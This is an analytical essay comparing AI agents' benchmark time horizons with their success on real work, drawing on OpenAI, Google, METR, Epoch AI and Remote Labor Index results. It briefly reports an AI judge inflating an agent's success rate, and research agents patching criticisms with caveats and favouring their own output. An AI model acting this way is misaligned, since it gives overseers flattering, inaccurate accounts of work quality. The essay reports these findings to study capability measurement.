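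Bin Tareaf and colleagues suggest that researchers running medical trials either commit to the newest model available when they register the trial or design the trial so that they can replace the model along the way. But if a trial with 400 patients switches models halfway through, only 200 patients provide evidence about each model, and each estimate is about 1.4 times as uncertain as it would have been with all 400.

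## Do trends on AI benchmarks carry over to real work?

AI is getting better at real work as well as on benchmarks, but the real tasks it can complete reliably are much shorter than benchmark trends suggest. It is less clear whether AI is also improving more slowly at real work than on benchmarks, because the answer depends on the required success rate and on which tasks people give it. Fast progress on a narrow set of tasks can make AI look more capable than it is, just as an outdated test can make it look less capable. Some of the best evidence comes from AI companies' records of their own staff's work.

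### Sixteen minutes at OpenAI, nine at Google

Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these records with benchmark trends in November 2026. By his calculation, AI agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a person about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. Benchmark-based estimates are roughly 9 hours for OpenAI and 6 hours for Google, which are 33 and 41 times longer.

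Naam estimates the longer figures for newer models from their ECI scores. He relies on a pattern among the models METR has tested, in which the time horizon at 80% success doubled with about every five points on the ECI. A score five points too high would therefore double the apparent gap. But the gap is large even without this conversion. The longest 80% horizon in his chart of METR's results is 4 hours, for Claude Mythos Preview in early 2026, which is 15 times OpenAI's 16 minutes.

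OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) explains how the company measured coding agents' success on its own work. The sample was the tasks that research staff had given the agents, not a fixed test, and an AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would need and left out those with an uncertain outcome.

These choices could make the agents look better than they are. Leaving out uncertain outcomes probably removes many open-ended tasks, whose success is hardest to judge. AI judges can also be too generous. The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* describes a test in which an AI judge gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 a success rate almost three times as high as human graders did. In the six months before the September report, staff also stepped in to help OpenAI's agents at least once in more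 than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

In November OpenAI published an update, with the same main title and a revised method, that gives success rates for tasks the agents completed on their own:

| Estimated human time | Success in March 2026 | Success in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success rates vary widely by type of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* adds that seemingly finished work can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

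Google published a similar chart with its Gemini 4 Argon model, but only for one period. The chart therefore shows the size of the gap at Google but not whether it is growing.

### Why an hour on a benchmark is not an hour at work

Part of the gap arises because METR mostly times skilled contractors who are new to the task. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* advises readers to think of a two-hour task as one that would take two hours for a new hire or freelancer, not for someone who knows the project.

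In a small comparison that METR made using issues from its own code, cited in Witkin's *Against the METR graph*, METR's engineers were 5 to 18 times faster than contractors. If OpenAI's estimates assume a person who knows the code, this difference could reduce a 33-fold gap to between 2-fold and 7-fold. OpenAI's September report refers only to the time "a human" would take, so the right correction is uncertain. Whose time a company should use also depends on whether its own experienced engineer or a freelancer would otherwise do the work.

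Real work is also messier than METR's tasks, which have clear instructions and a program that checks the answer. At work, Lee notes, it may be unclear what needs doing, and people may disagree afterwards about whether someone did it well. Staff also ask for impossible things, and the tools an agent relies on sometimes break, so even a perfect model would fail at some of these tasks.

Such failures shorten an 80% horizon much more than a 50% one. The model in the earlier example has horizons of 120 minutes at 50% success and 21 minutes at 80%. If a tenth of the requests are impossible, it has to succeed at 89% of the others to reach 80% overall. Its 80% horizon falls to 9 minutes, while its 50% horizon falls only to 91. If a fifth of the requests are impossible, a model has to succeed at all the others to reach 80%.

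Naam's 16-minute figure already includes a correction for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools, so the uncorrected figure is shorter. He says that uncertainty about the correction doesn't change his conclusions much. Errors in the estimated task lengths could also lower the success rate on apparently short tasks. If some tasks in the ten-minute group would really take an hour, agents will fail at more of them.

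### A fixed delay or a widening gap?

Real work can be far behind benchmarks and still be improving at the same rate. If benchmark horizons and real-work horizons both double every 3.6 months, a 33-fold gap is about five doublings, so real work is about 18 months behind. METR made a similar argument in the paper that introduced time horizons. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), a version of that paper, states that even if its measurements were off by a factor of ten, in under a decade agents would be able to do a large share of the software tasks that take people days or weeks. At the current pace, a tenfold error would change the date by about a year.

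If real work improves more slowly, the gap grows without limit. This table starts from a 33-fold gap and assumes that benchmark horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months:

| Doubling time on real work | Gap after one year | Gap after two years | Time for real work to reach today's benchmark horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.6 months | 33 times | 33 times | 1.5 years |
| 5 months | 63 times | 120 times | 2.1 years |
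| 19 months | 215 times | 1,400 times | 8 years |

Naam argues that the gap is widening. He finds that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than either METR's trend or the *AI 2027* scenario implied. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, it would have grown about 2.2-fold in those four months.

However, the speed of improvement depends heavily on the success rate. OpenAI's figures for March and October are enough for a rough calculation with METR's formula, treating every task in a group as having the group's middle length (2.8 or 5.7 hours):

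| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 1.3 times | 19 months |
| 50% | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 2.6 times | 5 months |
| 25% | 2.5 hours | 11.7 hours | 4.6 times | 3.2 months |

These horizons are very uncertain, because each month has only two success rates and most of the estimates fall outside the range of 2 to 8 hours. The October estimate of 16 minutes matches Naam's, but that may be partly luck, since he corrected for faulty tasks and this calculation doesn't. Comparing success rates directly requires no formula. In October, agents succeeded at 35% of the four-to-eight-hour tasks, a higher rate than they managed in March on tasks half as long. At that low level of reliability, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months.

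Benchmarks would have predicted somewhat faster growth. According to the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. If horizons double with every five points, they would have grown almost fourfold between March and October. On real work, horizons grew at that pace at 25% success, more slowly at 50% and hardly at all at 80%.

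Naam's conclusion seems right for work that has to succeed nearly every time. It is weaker for work where someone can easily check the result and try again, because an agent that finishes a long task half the time may still be very useful. Impossible requests could also keep the 80% horizon short even as the models get much better.

Changes in what staff delegate make the trend harder to interpret. OpenAI warned that they may explain part of the rise in success rates, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas de investigación* (2026). OpenAI's September report shows that staff were using agents much more for monitoring training runs and for technical help, the kinds of work agents do best, with success rates of 79% and 72%. If staff gave agents equal numbers of monitoring tasks and coding tasks with a 25% success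 rate, the average success rate would be 52%. With two monitoring tasks for every coding task, it would be 61%, even though the agents had not improved.

The bias can also go the other way. OpenAI found that staff were delegating longer and more high-level tasks. If they also chose harder tasks of the same length, the success rates would understate the improvement. METR's programmer trial had a similar problem, because the programmers chose which tasks to submit.

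### Is the benchmark trend itself sound?

Witkin thinks the benchmark trend could also be wrong. METR timed about three successful human attempts per task, mostly by people in its employees' professional networks, whom it paid by the hour with bonuses for speed. If every time were off by the same proportion, the doubling time wouldn't change, but Witkin argues that people with the right expertise might save far more time on long tasks than on short ones.

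Suppose the contractors take 3 times as long as an expert on a task that takes them one hour, and 12 times as long on a task that takes them 16 hours. The expert would then need 20 minutes for the first and 80 minutes for the second. Advancing from the first task to the second would be two doublings instead of four, so a doubling time of 3.6 months would become 7.2 months.

However, METR reviewed recordings of 50 attempts and found that people doing tasks of 5 to 15 minutes often spent between a quarter and three quarters of the time reading instructions or working out how to submit an answer. This overhead makes short tasks look longer than they are, and correcting for it would make the measured progress faster. It is therefore unclear which way the contractors' times bias the trend.

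Some readers of Witkin's article replied that the steady exponential growth matters more than the labels in minutes and hours. A later METR study partly supports them, since it found similar exponential trends in other fields, although at very different levels. But the tasks in that study also came from tests, so it is better evidence that the trend extends beyond programming than that it extends to ordinary work.

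METR agrees with much of what its critics say about the gap between benchmarks and real work. It describes its tasks as "much 'cleaner'" than real economically valuable work and reports that agents did worse on messier ones. It also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do eight hours of an experienced professional's work. Naam acknowledges that METR understood this gap and had estimated it at up to tenfold, and that *AI 2027* had also predicted one. The remaining disagreement is mainly about how large the gap is and whether it is growing.

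### Work that no program can grade

AI agents do worse when people judge the whole result than when a program checks it. In METR's *Research Update* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code for real software tasks passed the automatic tests 38% of the time. METR reviewed some of the code by hand and found none that the projects could have accepted unchanged. The model is now old, but the result shows that automatic tests can miss problems that would keep code from being accepted.

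METR's November 2026 update included tasks that call for judgement. Newsroom America reports that models produced nothing useful when asked to design tests of AI, and did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. A likely reason is that reinforcement learning works best where success is quick to check, and it may take a year to learn whether a research direction was a good choice.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own work. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Graded by hand, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% of that standard and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, although the two roughly tie on the ECI. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had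 trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

The averages are more informative than the number of tasks passed, because a model could improve from 40% to 82% without passing a single task. But the test was a snapshot comparison, so even the averages can't show how fast models are improving at Epoch AI's work.

Research with no set answer is harder still for AI agents. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, published in AI as Normal Technology, the newsletter of computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, describes what they call shadow evaluations. Their team gave agents the research questions from two unpublished AI papers, with thousands of dollars to spend and six days to work. The researchers who had written the original papers then reviewed the agents' two papers and rejected both.

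The agents proposed some directions that impressed the reviewers, but soon dropped them because of poor or artificial data. They gave up their most ambitious aims within a day and finished with more than half of their budget for AI models unspent. They responded to problems raised in automated reviews by adding caveats instead of changing course. Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have favoured their own approach. Some of the failures, such as ignoring a limit on the paper's length, also look easier to fix than poor judgement.

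Agents can now work for a very long time on tasks with a clear goal. In May 2026 Google announced that a team of agents had built an operating system for $917. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Kapoor, Narayanan and their colleagues criticised the announcement because the supposed single prompt was many thousands of lines long and Google had released neither the code nor the logs. Even so, they counted it as further evidence that agents can work on certain kinds of task for long periods without getting stuck.

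### Does open-ended work follow later?

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to transform society and to keep improving quickly, but they see a "growing chasm" between its performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones. They also argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how quickly people and organisations change. Someone could accept either claim without the other.

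The claim about organisations rests on the steps companies must take before a new ability has an economic effect. They have to build products around it, change how their staff work and deal with regulation. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) concludes that no laboratory milestone will suddenly put everyone out of work, even though jobs will change radically. He says his and Kapoor's framework holds unless the trend breaks, for example because of recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

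OpenAI shows how fast an organisation can change when few of these obstacles apply. Between May and October 2026, the amount of work agents did per researcher each calendar day rose from half an eight-hour workday to 5.7 eight-hour workdays. But OpenAI's staff build the tools themselves, so a hospital or a court would probably take much longer. Even OpenAI doesn't expect research as a whole to speed up as much as measures such as the number of experiments. As agents take over some tasks, those that are hardest to automate take up more of researchers' time and limit the overall pace.

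The gap between benchmarks and open-ended work may not keep growing, because AI may be improving at both in the same way, but later at open-ended work. The Remote Labor Index, the test with the overgenerous AI judge, gives some support for this. It has 240 paid freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and for the results here, people judged whether a client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's. The best agent's success rate rose from 2.5% to 16.1% in about eight months. The 16.1% figure covers only 218 of the projects, but it would still be 14.6% if the agent had failed all the others. Part of the increase may come from new software that lets agents operate graphical programs. The projects are also less open-ended than research, because a client specifies what to deliver.

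There are early signs in research too. OpenAI's staff credited people with all the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, released in September. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released two months later, some described developing ideas with Codex, the company's coding agent, and one credited the agent with key insights. Other teams still attributed every main idea to people. These are a few staff members' recollections, and the difference could reflect a change in how people use the agent as much as a change in its ability.

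Zvi Mowshowitz goes much further, reading METR's study of Anthropic as showing no clear obstacle to further acceleration. He says that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. That would require agents to make good decisions about research, and they have done worst on tests of that kind of judgement. Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check, so a faster rise in it can't show that agents have learned to make those decisions well.

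Repeated measurements of the delay could help decide between the two views. If real work trails benchmarks by a fixed time, the delay will stay at about 18 months. If real-work horizons double every 5 months and benchmark horizons every 3.6 months, the delay will grow to about 21.5 months after one year and 25 months after two. But a twofold error in either horizon changes the estimated delay by 3.6 months, so one more year of data like OpenAI's would probably not settle the question.

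Researchers could get better data by testing each new model on the same private set of real tasks, including open-ended ones. People who know the work would need to time the tasks and grade the results without knowing which came from AI. The Remote Labor Index already has fixed projects and human graders. If the odds of success kept rising at the pace of those eight months, the best agent would complete half of the projects by early 2027. This projection deserves little confidence because it rests on two results, but a completion rate still near 16% by then would be evidence against a short delay.

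Even a rapid rise would not test the claim about organisations. To test it, researchers would have to follow particular employers and record how long each takes to start relying on agents for a task once agents can do it well enough.
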